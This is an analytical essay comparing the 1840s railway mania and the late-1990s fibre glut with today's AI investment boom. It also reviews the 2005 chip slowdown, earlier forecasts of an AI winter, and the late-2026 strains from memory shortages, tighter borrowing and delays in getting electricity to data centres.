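No single event ended the boom. Share prices peaked in July 1845, before companies had spent most of the money, then fell as interest rates rose, the harvest failed and companies called in the rest of the money shareholders had promised. A banking panic in 1847 hardly slowed construction. Prices reached their lowest point in October 1849, after companies had slashed their dividends and the accounting tricks of George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter, had come to light. Odlyzko's share index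 had fallen 64%, from 167.9 to 60.5.

Investors had expected far too much traffic. Odlyzko calculates that their plans required railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850–1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Lines also cost about 50% more to build than planned, revenue was 30–40% below the official projections, and operating expenses took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Together these errors would have cut a promised return of 7% to about 2.5%, less than the roughly 3% that government bonds paid.

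| Year | Miles open | Investment | Share of national output | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £1,918 |
| 1852 | 7,336 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | £2,045 |
| 1856 | 8,707 | £9.0 million | 1.2% | £2,527 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £10.9 million | 1.4% | £2,530 |

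Nobody recorded how full trains were, so revenue per mile is the nearest measure of unused capacity. It fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 and took until 1855–56 to recover. The measure is imperfect because the later lines served smaller places and fares may have changed. Hardly any railway company went bankrupt, and almost every line stayed open. Ordinary shareholders, to whom a company owes no fixed payment, bore most of the loss. Holders of bonds, or of preference shares with a prior claim on profits, almost always did well.

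### The telecom boom

American companies laid nearly 40 million miles of optical fibre in about five years for some $90 billion, according to Fordahl (2002) of the Associated Press. That was about 0.2% of American output a year, far less than the share spent on railways. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Business Times, gives a broader figure of roughly $500 billion for late-1990s spending on telecom networks. If all of that spending was American and spread over five years, it came to about 1% of American output a year.

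The companies were relying on a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Dreazen traces the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online, but afterwards it doubled roughly once a year. Over four years, doubling every three months multiplies traffic about 65,000-fold, while doubling every year multiplies it 16-fold.

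Even the 16-fold figure overstates the growth in total demand, because the internet was still a small part of the network. According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the internet used 10% of American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private business lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. If internet traffic grew 16-fold over the next four years and the rest grew at those rates, the total would have grown about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth to the end of 2001.

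Over the same four years, potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Miles of fibre grew fivefold, and the capacity of each fibre grew about 100-fold because new equipment could send many colours of light down one strand. Most of the glut therefore came from technical progress, which increased capacity far faster than the number of customers. Something similar could happen in AI if chips and algorithms improve much faster than demand grows.

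Global Crossing went bankrupt despite a sound traffic forecast. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko recalls that the company planned its transatlantic cable on the correct assumption that traffic would double every year, but also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the cable, ships and permits they needed. Rivals who believed traffic was doubling every 100 days built anyway.

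Prices collapsed. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography reported by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank. Most long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, including 360networks, XO and Global Crossing, and WorldCom followed after an accounting fraud. But Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecom services was still rising and that the crash had hit suppliers.

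### How much of the fibre was in use

Accounts of the bust often claim that Americans were using only 3% or 5% of their fibre in 2001. Deseret News printed the 5% figure in June 2001 without a source. The 3% figure came from a Merrill Lynch report that March. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) reports that, according to the Merrill Lynch analysts, the figure measured average traffic as a share of available capacity, not the share of fibres in use. It did not account for the spare capacity that networks keep for breakdowns, about 40% of the total, or for the busiest hours, when data traffic might reach 20 times its average. The normal share in 1985–1990 was about 15%, so networks in 2001 carried about a fifth of their normal load, which is still a large glut.

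Dreazen reported TeleGeography's estimate that 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. A few months later the firm gave a fuller estimate in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003). About 10% of fibres carried traffic, and companies had equipped only 10% of the channels in those fibres, so they were using about 1% of what all the fibres could have carried with full equipment. The consultancy TeleChoice found about 20% of fibres lit on routes between the largest American cities, according to Channel Futures (2001), but it had worked with the carriers, who wanted investors to believe that there was no glut. Around 2001–2003, then, companies were probably using 10–20% of their fibres and roughly 1% of the fibres' potential capacity.

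Much of the spare fibre was also a sensible reserve. Rights of way and digging cost far more than the glass, so a company opening a trench would lay a cable of up to 432 strands to avoid digging again. Unlit fibre was only partly finished capacity. Qwest, one of the carriers, told regulators that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). A data-centre building with a power connection but no chips would be similarly unfinished.

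How long the fibre took to fill is uncertain. Merrill Lynch's analysts expected carriers to need new capacity within about two years, and TeleChoice thought the unlit fibre could run out by 2004. *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"*, published by Network Computing in April 2006, reported that the unlit fibre was only beginning to come into use. The Business Times repeats the common view that the network eventually filled up. In one discussion, however, Odlyzko gave his impression that carriers never lit much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market. They pulled the better fibre through empty ducts that earlier builders had left in the ground, and these ducts may have been the most useful thing the boom left behind. Another engineer in the discussion thought most of the old fibre should still work. Odlyzko asked for hard data from even one large carrier, but nobody supplied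 any.

### How cheap capacity reached new users

Bankruptcy lets a new owner charge less. Suppose a network costs $1 billion to build, its owner pays 10% interest on that sum, and running it costs $20 million a year. The owner needs $120 million a year from customers. If the owner goes bankrupt and a buyer pays $100 million for the network, the buyer needs only $30 million a year, $10 million for interest and $20 million for running costs, and can charge a quarter of the old price. Competitors that still owe their original debts can't match that price, so some of them also fail and sell their networks cheaply.

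Dreazen described the start of this process in 2002, as carriers prepared to leave bankruptcy free of debt and able to undercut their rivals. Level 3 had lost more than 95% of its market value, but it had raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and was buying weaker companies. Low prices then made new uses practical. Network Computing credited internet telephone calls with leading the demand for unlit, or "dark", fibre. The share of American academic institutions with a dark-fibre link to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011, according to figures in Communications of the ACM.

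Railways gained new users even though their lines were not sold off cheaply. Established companies had bought or leased many smaller lines at generous prices, which lowered dividends for their own shareholders. Trains kept running because fares and freight charges brought in about twice the cost of operating them, although the surplus was a poor return on the cost of construction. Freight provided most of the new business. Freight revenue was £2.2 million in 1845, little more than half of passenger revenue. It overtook passenger revenue in 1852 and reached £14.2 million by 1860.

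Some of the capacity was in the wrong places. William Quinn, who wrote a history of financial bubbles with John Turner, told Harford that the mania gave Britain a badly designed network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the network was inefficient but thinks a central plan drawn up in the 1840s would probably have been worse, because few people then understood how railways affected growth. Fibre builders made a similar mistake, laying too much between big cities and too little to homes and offices.

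### What stopped after the busts

New projects nearly stopped. Parliament approved 8 miles of railway in 1850, and in 1860 annual investment was still a quarter of its 1847 level. The network kept growing, but its growth slowed from 22% a year between 1845 and 1850 to about 5% a year in the 1850s. Much of the early growth after the crash came from lines that companies had already started, since finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. In telecoms, Dreazen thought it would be almost impossible for a new fibre company to raise money, and by 2003 announcements of new undersea cables had virtually ceased.

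Demand for the most advanced equipment also fell, even though internet traffic in the United States grew 85% in 2002. During the boom, manufacturers had promoted systems that used an extra band of light to fit more traffic into each fibre. By 2003 the Japanese company NTT was almost the only customer for these systems, because other carriers already had more capacity than they could fill.

### What the pattern would predict for AI

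Investment in AI is between the two booms in size. The Business Times expects Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend about $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, equal to about 2% of American output, though some of the money will be spent abroad. If the earlier pattern held, shareholders and lenders would take heavy losses, companies would order much less new capacity for five to ten years, and computing would become cheap enough for many more people to use.

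The railway figures also allow a rough estimate of how much compute buyers would still add in a bust. Suppose spending on AI chips followed the path of railway investment after 1847, falling 70% in three years and 78% in five, while price-performance kept improving ×1.4 a year. Buyers would then get about 80% as much new compute in the third year as in the peak year, and about 120% as much in the fifth. Before retirements, the total stock would keep rising by a roughly steady amount each year. Retirements would be larger than for railways or fibre because a chip may be profitable for only two to five years. If price-performance stopped improving too, purchases of new compute in the fifth year would be 78% below the peak.

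A finished AI model, like a railway, stays useful without further growth. But if new AI capabilities depend on compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues propose, the busts are better evidence that AI use would spread than that capabilities would stay on their earlier trend. The weak market for advanced fibre equipment suggests that owners of spare AI capacity might also be slow to pay for the next generation of models.

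Quinn finds the 1840s railway bubble somewhat reassuring because banks stayed out of it, and bubbles do less damage when they do, but AI companies now borrow heavily. Odlyzko finds the comparison between railways and AI unconvincing. He told Harford that people knew how railways worked and what they were for, and he does not think that is true of generative AI.

### Technologies that did not recover

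People remember the railway and telecom busts because railways and the internet succeeded, so examples chosen this way will always show a recovery. A fair test would list every technology that had attracted heavy investment before a crash and count how many recovered, but nobody seems to have made such a list. Even railways had mixed results. Investors who held on after the 1830s mania eventually did well, but a third mania in the 1860s was disastrous for investors, and Odlyzko thinks it debatable whether the public gained more from it than investors lost.

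Canals are a less encouraging case. Britain had a canal mania in the early 1790s, though a much smaller one. The promoters of the Union Canal in Scotland forecast a cost of £246,322 and yearly revenue of £52,728. By 1827–28 the canal had cost £448,956 and was earning £15,538, for a return of 2.7% instead of the promised 20%. A few canals made a great deal of money until railways took their traffic. By the early 1840s investors valued the whole canal network at about £18 million and the railways at £57 million. Most canals were useful for decades, but railways arrived before many of them had recovered their costs.

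Supersonic passenger flight attracted heavy public investment and did not recover. Britain and France paid to develop Concorde, but only their own national airlines flew it in regular service, with 14 aircraft between them, and both stopped in 2003. The aircraft used so much fuel per passenger that a lower purchase price could not create a mass market. Leftover capacity helps later users only if it does something they want at a running cost they are willing to pay.

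An observer in 1849 or 2002 could have seen that people still wanted railways and the internet. Railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, through the worst of the crash, and internet traffic kept growing in 2002 while carriers went bankrupt. Sales of Lisp machines, by contrast, fell along with the companies that made them. The equivalent sign for AI would be how much work customers give AI systems after investment has fallen. Growth in use before then is weaker evidence, because investors are still paying part of the cost. To show lasting demand, use would have to hold up once prices covered at least the cost of running the models.

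## The chip slowdown of 2005 and later forecasts of an AI slowdown

Railway building and fibre orders collapsed while trains and optical equipment kept improving. In the mid-2000s, by contrast, customers kept buying processors, but each new one was only a little faster than the last. This is the clearest historical case of growth in hardware performance slowing down, and AI's large expansion of compute began a few years later. Since then, several people have forecast that the expansion was about to end.

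### The end of Dennard scaling

Processors are made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, its power use falls in proportion to its area. This relationship, now called Dennard scaling, lets engineers fit more transistors on a chip of the same size without making it run hotter.

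According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), each generation of chips typically shrank everything by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many transistors could fit into the same area, and each could switch 1.4 times as often. The energy of one switch depends on the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of its voltage, so it fell by a factor of about 2.8 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

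power = transistors × switching rate × energy per switch = 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.8 = 1

The new chip did 2.8 times as much work on the same power.

Keeping a chip's power constant depended on lowering the voltage with each generation, and eventually engineers could not. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on. Thresholds started near 800 millivolts, so for years the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s it accounted for a noticeable part of a chip's power, and voltages almost stopped falling. Energy per switch then fell only 1.4-fold per generation. With twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as fast, power doubled (2 × 1.4 ÷ 1.4 = 2). To stay within the old power limit, a designer could run only half the chip at the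 higher speed, for a 1.4-fold gain instead of 2.8-fold.

Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. After adjusting for transistor size, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 and used 23 times the power. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts of heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and brought forward its first dual-core designs by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. Intel's Paul Otellini explained the decision in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*: "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W."

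Thompson (2020) measured how far processor improvement slowed.

| Period | Yearly gain in processor performance |
|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% |
| 2015–2018 | 4% |

Preshing on Programming's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports similar figures for programs that run on one core, with a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004 and a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years. Growth in performance per dollar also slowed. Thompson estimates that it fell from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, which lengthened the doubling time from under two years to about nine.

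### How AI's compute kept growing

Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps only if programmers can divide the work among the cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 64 cores make it about nine times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Many ordinary programs gained little, while neural networks gained far more, as the results with graphics cards had shown.

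Slower improvement in processors also made specialised chips a better investment. A company that designs its own chip has to recover the cost before ordinary processors catch up. Thompson estimated that a company designing a chip 100 times as fast as a processor would need to use about 83,000 of the chips to recover that cost if processors improved 48% a year, but only 15,000 if they improved 8%. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* links this slowdown to the move of deep learning and Bitcoin mining onto specialised chips. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in service from 2015, ran typical neural-network jobs 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, using less than half the power.

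AI developers then bought far more chips and ran them for longer. In *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) cite a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. At Thompson's rates, ordinary processors improved about 1.6-fold in those six years. A forecast of AI's compute based on processor speed would have been too low by a factor of well over 100,000.

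The computing industry did not have a winter either. Sales of the main family of PC processors kept growing until 2011, when they reached about 350 million a year. But the 2005 slowdown affected one input while others had plenty of room to grow, and a future slowdown might affect several at once. The substitutes also have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029. Developers are unlikely to accept much longer runs than that, so they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

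### The 2022 forecast that training would become unaffordable

OpenAI researchers reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. The early essay *On AI and Compute* describes arguments by Carey and Garfinkel that this pace was unsustainable. Garfinkel added that if recent progress had required so much compute, adding more might achieve less than people hoped.

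Lohn and Musser worked out when the trend would have to stop by extending it at constant prices. They used the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at a thousand trillion operations a second. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost at least $1.65 million.

| Date | Cost of the largest model on the trend | Comparable spending |
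|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of national output |
| June 2026 | More than US national output | |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the forecast cost of training would pass US national output in May 2027 instead of June 2026, because spending would still have to grow about eightfold a year. Under the same forecast, by the end of 2025 one model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if the chip count were ten times too low, that date would move by only a year.

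They correctly predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected it already had. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the old rate. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by Epoch AI's 10,000-fold rise gives about 36 million petaFLOPS-days for the largest runs of 2026, whereas the old trend would have required roughly 100 billion. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that OpenAI spent about $480 million on all its final training runs in 2024, roughly what the old trend would have required for a single model in 2021.

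They were less accurate in their wider expectation that progress would depend more on better algorithms and on models built for particular uses than on much larger runs. A later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also reported signs that demand for the largest models was slowing. Growth of fivefold a year is slower than 11.5-fold but still fast, and it was enough to keep scale at the centre of AI development.

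Lohn and Musser's premise about coordinating many chips failed most clearly. They called traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, when one of the biggest used 4,480 graphics processors. A training run of 36 million petaFLOPS-days would take that many of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips about 22 years, so developers must have learned to use far more chips together. Lohn and Musser also found that computing prices had hardly fallen since 2017, but price-performance later began to improve again.

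Their premise about budgets may have been wrong only in its timing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, spending on final training runs will grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's spending on them would rise from $480 million in 2024 to about $6 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2028 and $1 trillion in 2030. This slower trend would reach the same kind of limit a few years later.

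### The 2023 argument over a new winter

In early 2023 William Eden argued on Twitter that a new AI winter was coming. He thought AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand for the most valuable work. He doubted they would improve much, because price-performance had stopped improving exponentially and the world would probably get no more than another 100-fold increase in compute. He also doubted they would make much money. Estimates at the time put the cost of a ChatGPT answer at three to ten times that of a Google search.

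A researcher in AI governance replied with an essay that put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide AI investment. That definition is loose, since corporate investment in AI apparently fell 49% between 2014 and 2015 and few people remember that as a winter.

On reliability, the reply pointed out that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, where it often fails, and stop noticing tasks it has mastered. GPT-3 had sorted none of 50 lists of ten numbers correctly in an earlier test, while ChatGPT sorted five out of five. The comparison is informal because ChatGPT was given only five lists, but it shows why current failures are a poor guide to later performance. Self-driving cars were a harder case for the reply because they had disappointed expectations for a decade. Yet companies in the field raised more than $12 billion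 in 2021, so missed expectations do not always drive investors away.

One commenter agreed with Eden, noting that GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, while GPT-3 came about a year after GPT-2. Another attributed the longer gap to a change of method after OpenAI found that its models were too large for the amount of text it had trained them on. Release dates alone can't settle the disagreement, because developers may improve their existing models between major releases.

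Eden's hardware argument looked sound until price-performance began to rise again in mid-2024. His ceiling on world compute is still untested. If chip sales had grown 2.5-fold a year since his forecast, they would now be about 25 times as large and at that rate would reach his 100-fold figure in early 2028.

The profitability argument is partly refuted. The reply cited OpenAI's hope of $1 billion in revenue in 2024, but *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts its annualised revenue for 2024 at $6 billion. AI companies' costs have also grown, however, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean profit. Capital spending has risen instead of halving. The reply's 5% forecast still has more than three years to run.

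A year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the opposite forecast. CNAS (2024) thought that private money could pay for training runs with about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, without breakthroughs in chip design. Effective compute counts algorithmic progress as well as hardware. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, a million-fold gain takes four to six years. Growth so far is consistent with that forecast, but the later part depends on companies finding money for budgets they have not yet needed.

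### The reports of November 2024

The third forecast came from inside the industry. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), written for Georgetown's law school, summarises reports by Reuters, The Information and Bloomberg that gains from larger training runs were shrinking. OpenAI employees had said that Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, was not reliably better than GPT-4 at some tasks. Google and Anthropic were reportedly having similar trouble.

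The proposed cause was a shortage of data. Developers had improved their models by training them on ever more human writing, and they were running out of unused text. AI-generated text was a risky substitute, because models trained on it may get worse. Sparks also cited banks and technology firms that saw little return from AI, and concluded that developers would have to change their methods fundamentally or face a "Third AI Winter". Sam Altman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, denied that scaling was failing, though both had reasons to be optimistic in public.

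The narrow claim about Orion was probably right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and GPT-5 overtook it a few months later, probably without a larger training run. Developers had found another use for their chips, training reasoning models partly on questions whose answers a computer can check. This reduces the need for new human writing.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows no slowdown. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a gain of 16.5 points in the first 21 months and 24.7 in the next 21. A point on the index may not be worth the same to customers at every level, but a stall of the kind Sparks feared would have been visible.

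The predicted shortage of training data may also still come. The new method needs answers that can be checked, and these are plentiful in mathematics and programming but much scarcer in fields such as law or management, so it could run short of material there. People still dispute whether AI is producing the returns that Sparks's banks were looking for.

In each case, people had identified a real limit on one input but underestimated how far developers could increase the others. A forecast based on processor speed would have been wrong in 2005 for the same reason. This record is a reason to distrust any new forecast based on a single trend. It is weaker evidence that growth will continue, because much of the substitution depended on spending, which also has a limit. Less than a fourfold increase in spending at the four largest companies would bring it to the share of national output that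 Britain put into railways in 1847.

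## How computing growth could slow: the position in late 2026

The forecasts of 2022 to 2024 each concerned one limit, which developers got past by spending more or using their chips differently. In late 2026 memory chips are scarce, lenders want higher interest and some data centres are waiting for electricity. Because these limits have come at the same time, developers have less room to work around them. Spending has not fallen yet. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta totalled more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

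### Price-performance and the memory shortage

Memory is now the main threat to the usual 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance. An AI chip does arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Three companies make all of it, and customers have already booked almost all the AI memory due in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *AI investment to exceed $1 trillion in 2027* (2026), an Italian article on a November report by the rating agency Moody's.

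Scarce memory makes finished servers more expensive. When Barclays downgraded Dell, HPE and NetApp in October, its analysts attributed the companies' strong sales to business customers more to memory costs than to any move into AI (ITPro (2026), *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said higher memory and storage prices would account for part of the company's increased spending in the first half of 2027 (United Daily News (2026), *Microsoft's capital spending falls short of expectations*).

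If memory makes up a third of a server's cost and its price doubles, the server costs a third more. A year's 1.4-fold improvement in chips then gives the buyer only about 1.05 times as much computing per dollar. The memory shortage could last for years. Epoch AI estimates that an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, and memory factories may not be much quicker.

Rising prices also make spending a poor guide to compute. The 84% rise in spending would have bought about 2.6 times as much compute as a year earlier if price-performance had kept improving at its usual rate, but only 1.84 times as much if it had stopped improving. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the higher figure, so by the time of that estimate the shortage had probably not much reduced the compute buyers got for their money.

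### What forecasters expect companies to spend

In October, Moody's expected the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave to reach nearly $1 trillion in 2027 (Reuters, *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*, 2026). By the end of November it expected more than $1 trillion, compared with about $800 billion in 2026, and it expected no weakening of demand for AI computing in the coming year.

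Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect AI-related spending across the whole industry to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028. It also reports that Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to increase their spending by 50% to $1.2 trillion, and that the London research firm Entext expects growth of about 25%.

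The next table turns these forecasts into growth in compute. The middle column gives growth in spending, and the last two multiply it by two assumed rates of improvement in price-performance.

| Forecast | Spending | Compute bought, price-performance ×1.4 | Compute bought, price-performance flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's and Entext, 2027 | about ×1.25 | ×1.75 | ×1.25 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2027 | ×1.5 | ×2.1 | ×1.5 |
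| JPMorgan, 2027 | nearly ×2 | up to ×2.8 | up to ×2 |
| JPMorgan, 2028 | about ×1 | ×1.4 | ×1 |

JPMorgan's forecast for 2028 is the most relevant to a compute slowdown. The bank expects a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when companies' plans for the following quarter are "basically flat". Its longer forecast has the industry building 151 gigawatts of data centres for $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, which is no higher than the 2027 figure.

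S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also assumes a turning point in 2028, when revenue accelerates and capital expenditure grows more slowly. S&P's total is higher than Moody's mainly because it includes SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Tech giants lost $900 billion in value because of AI* (2026). JPMorgan's asset-management arm is a little more confident than the bank's debt analysts and expects strong spending well into 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan Says AI Boom Is Driving A 'Rare' Profit Cycle*.

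Spending growth may slow first at Chinese companies. Moody's expects spending by the leading ones to rise 115%, from $65 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2026, and then 18%, to $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

However, forecasts have been too low all year. In January, Moody's expected the same six companies to invest $500 billion in data centres in 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody's says*, 2026) and $600 billion in 2027 (Capacity, 2026). Later forecasts are higher, perhaps partly because they cover all capital expenditure rather than only data centres. But the investment manager PIMCO found that analysts' average forecast for the five largest cloud companies in 2026 also rose, from about $480 billion at the start of the year to nearly $690 billion by May.

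The companies then stopped raising their spending plans. For 2026, the four in Fitzgerald's count planned to spend at least $640 billion as of January, $720–745 billion as of July and $720–740 billion as of October. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans imply $205–225 billion in the last quarter, roughly the same as in the third. The comparison is inexact because some companies leave leased equipment out of their guidance. Still, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase, so Fitzgerald thinks these four alone will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

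### The fall in borrowing and share prices

For years the largest companies paid for data centres out of profits, but that is ending. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell 70% at the four companies, from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The six companies Moody's covers generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, about $156 billion less than they are spending in 2026. If spending reached $1 trillion and their cash did not grow, the gap would be $356 billion. S&P does not expect free cash flow at the six it covers to recover until 2029.

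Companies therefore need to borrow more, just as borrowing has become harder. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by the Financial Times, Axios and the New York Times. Rising interest rates across the economy explain some of the fall. War with Iran and higher oil prices pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates again (Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*).

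Lenders have also become choosier about AI. The extra interest they want on risky AI debt rose by more than half in six months, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* (2026), while Meta and Alphabet have paid only modestly more. CoreWeave sold bonds at a yield of 9.675% in June, and by mid-October the yield had reached 15% (CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* (2026)). Bonds for individual sites have also fallen. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* reports that debt for Meta's Hyperion project slipped to just under 92 cents on the dollar and debt for Microsoft's Project Excalibur to below 88. The builders of those sites have already received their money, but the lower prices make the next loan more expensive.

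Shareholders have also begun to punish spending. Meta's shares fell nearly 7% in a day in October, after it reported higher revenue than expected and plans to spend more (*Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil*, The Korea Times, 2026). By late November, Oracle, Alphabet and some chipmakers were 25–45% below their June highs, while Apple, which stayed out of the AI spending race, had gained nearly 20% (*Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*, UA.News). If that continues, managers will have a reason to spend less even where they can still borrow.

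Customers have not left so far. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% over the year to September and Amazon's grew 39%. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together had nearly $1.7 trillion of signed orders, though some came from AI developers that the sellers finance, which makes those orders a less independent sign of demand. ITPro cites reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue is heading for $50 billion, about $20 billion short of earlier estimates, and that Anthropic's is heading for more than $100 billion by the end of the year.

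The research firm Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but expects AI to bring them no more than $3.6 trillion. As with the railways, the owners would lose money even though people used the infrastructure heavily. Gartner also expects 80% of "neoclouds", specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to lose their independence by 2030.

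The drop in borrowing will take time to affect the number of chips. Builders raise most of a project's money at the start, and data centres take years to finish, so JPMorgan's analysts write that funding in 2027 "is really for 2028". Capital expenditure could therefore keep rising through 2027, even after the event that ends the growth.

### Electricity and local opposition

A new data centre may wait years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Key4biz's account of the Moody's report. Some American utility regulators now refuse to connect projects that do not supply their own power, and several developers plan to generate electricity on site. On-site generation avoids the wait but adds to the cost. Moody's expects chip shortages and limited power to make American construction slower and more expensive than planned.

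Public opposition adds a further delay. Parekh cites the data firm RegLayer, which counted at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year, and a University of Pennsylvania poll found over 60% of Americans against new data centres in their area. Governors including Greg Abbott of Texas and Kathy Hochul of New York moved to make developers cover their own costs or to pause projects. The brokerage Bernstein considers only about 35% of the American pipeline credible. Developers often propose more sites than they intend to build, so the other 65% is not a measure of lost capacity.

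The British company Nscale shows how far data-centre plans can exceed the available power. In August it had about 25,000 advanced chips online, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic can leave a $45 billion contract if Nscale's West Virginia project is badly delayed. The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had pulled out as the main customer for Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged.

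If a chip is profitable for two to five years, a year in a warehouse waiting for power uses up between a fifth and a half of that time. A sensible buyer will therefore postpone the order until the building has power, so a shortage of electricity appears in the accounts as lower spending on chips. Something like this happened at Microsoft, which spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had estimated, because outside companies delivered computing capacity late. Delays can also hurt lenders. About $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico fell into difficulty after delays to its power permits.

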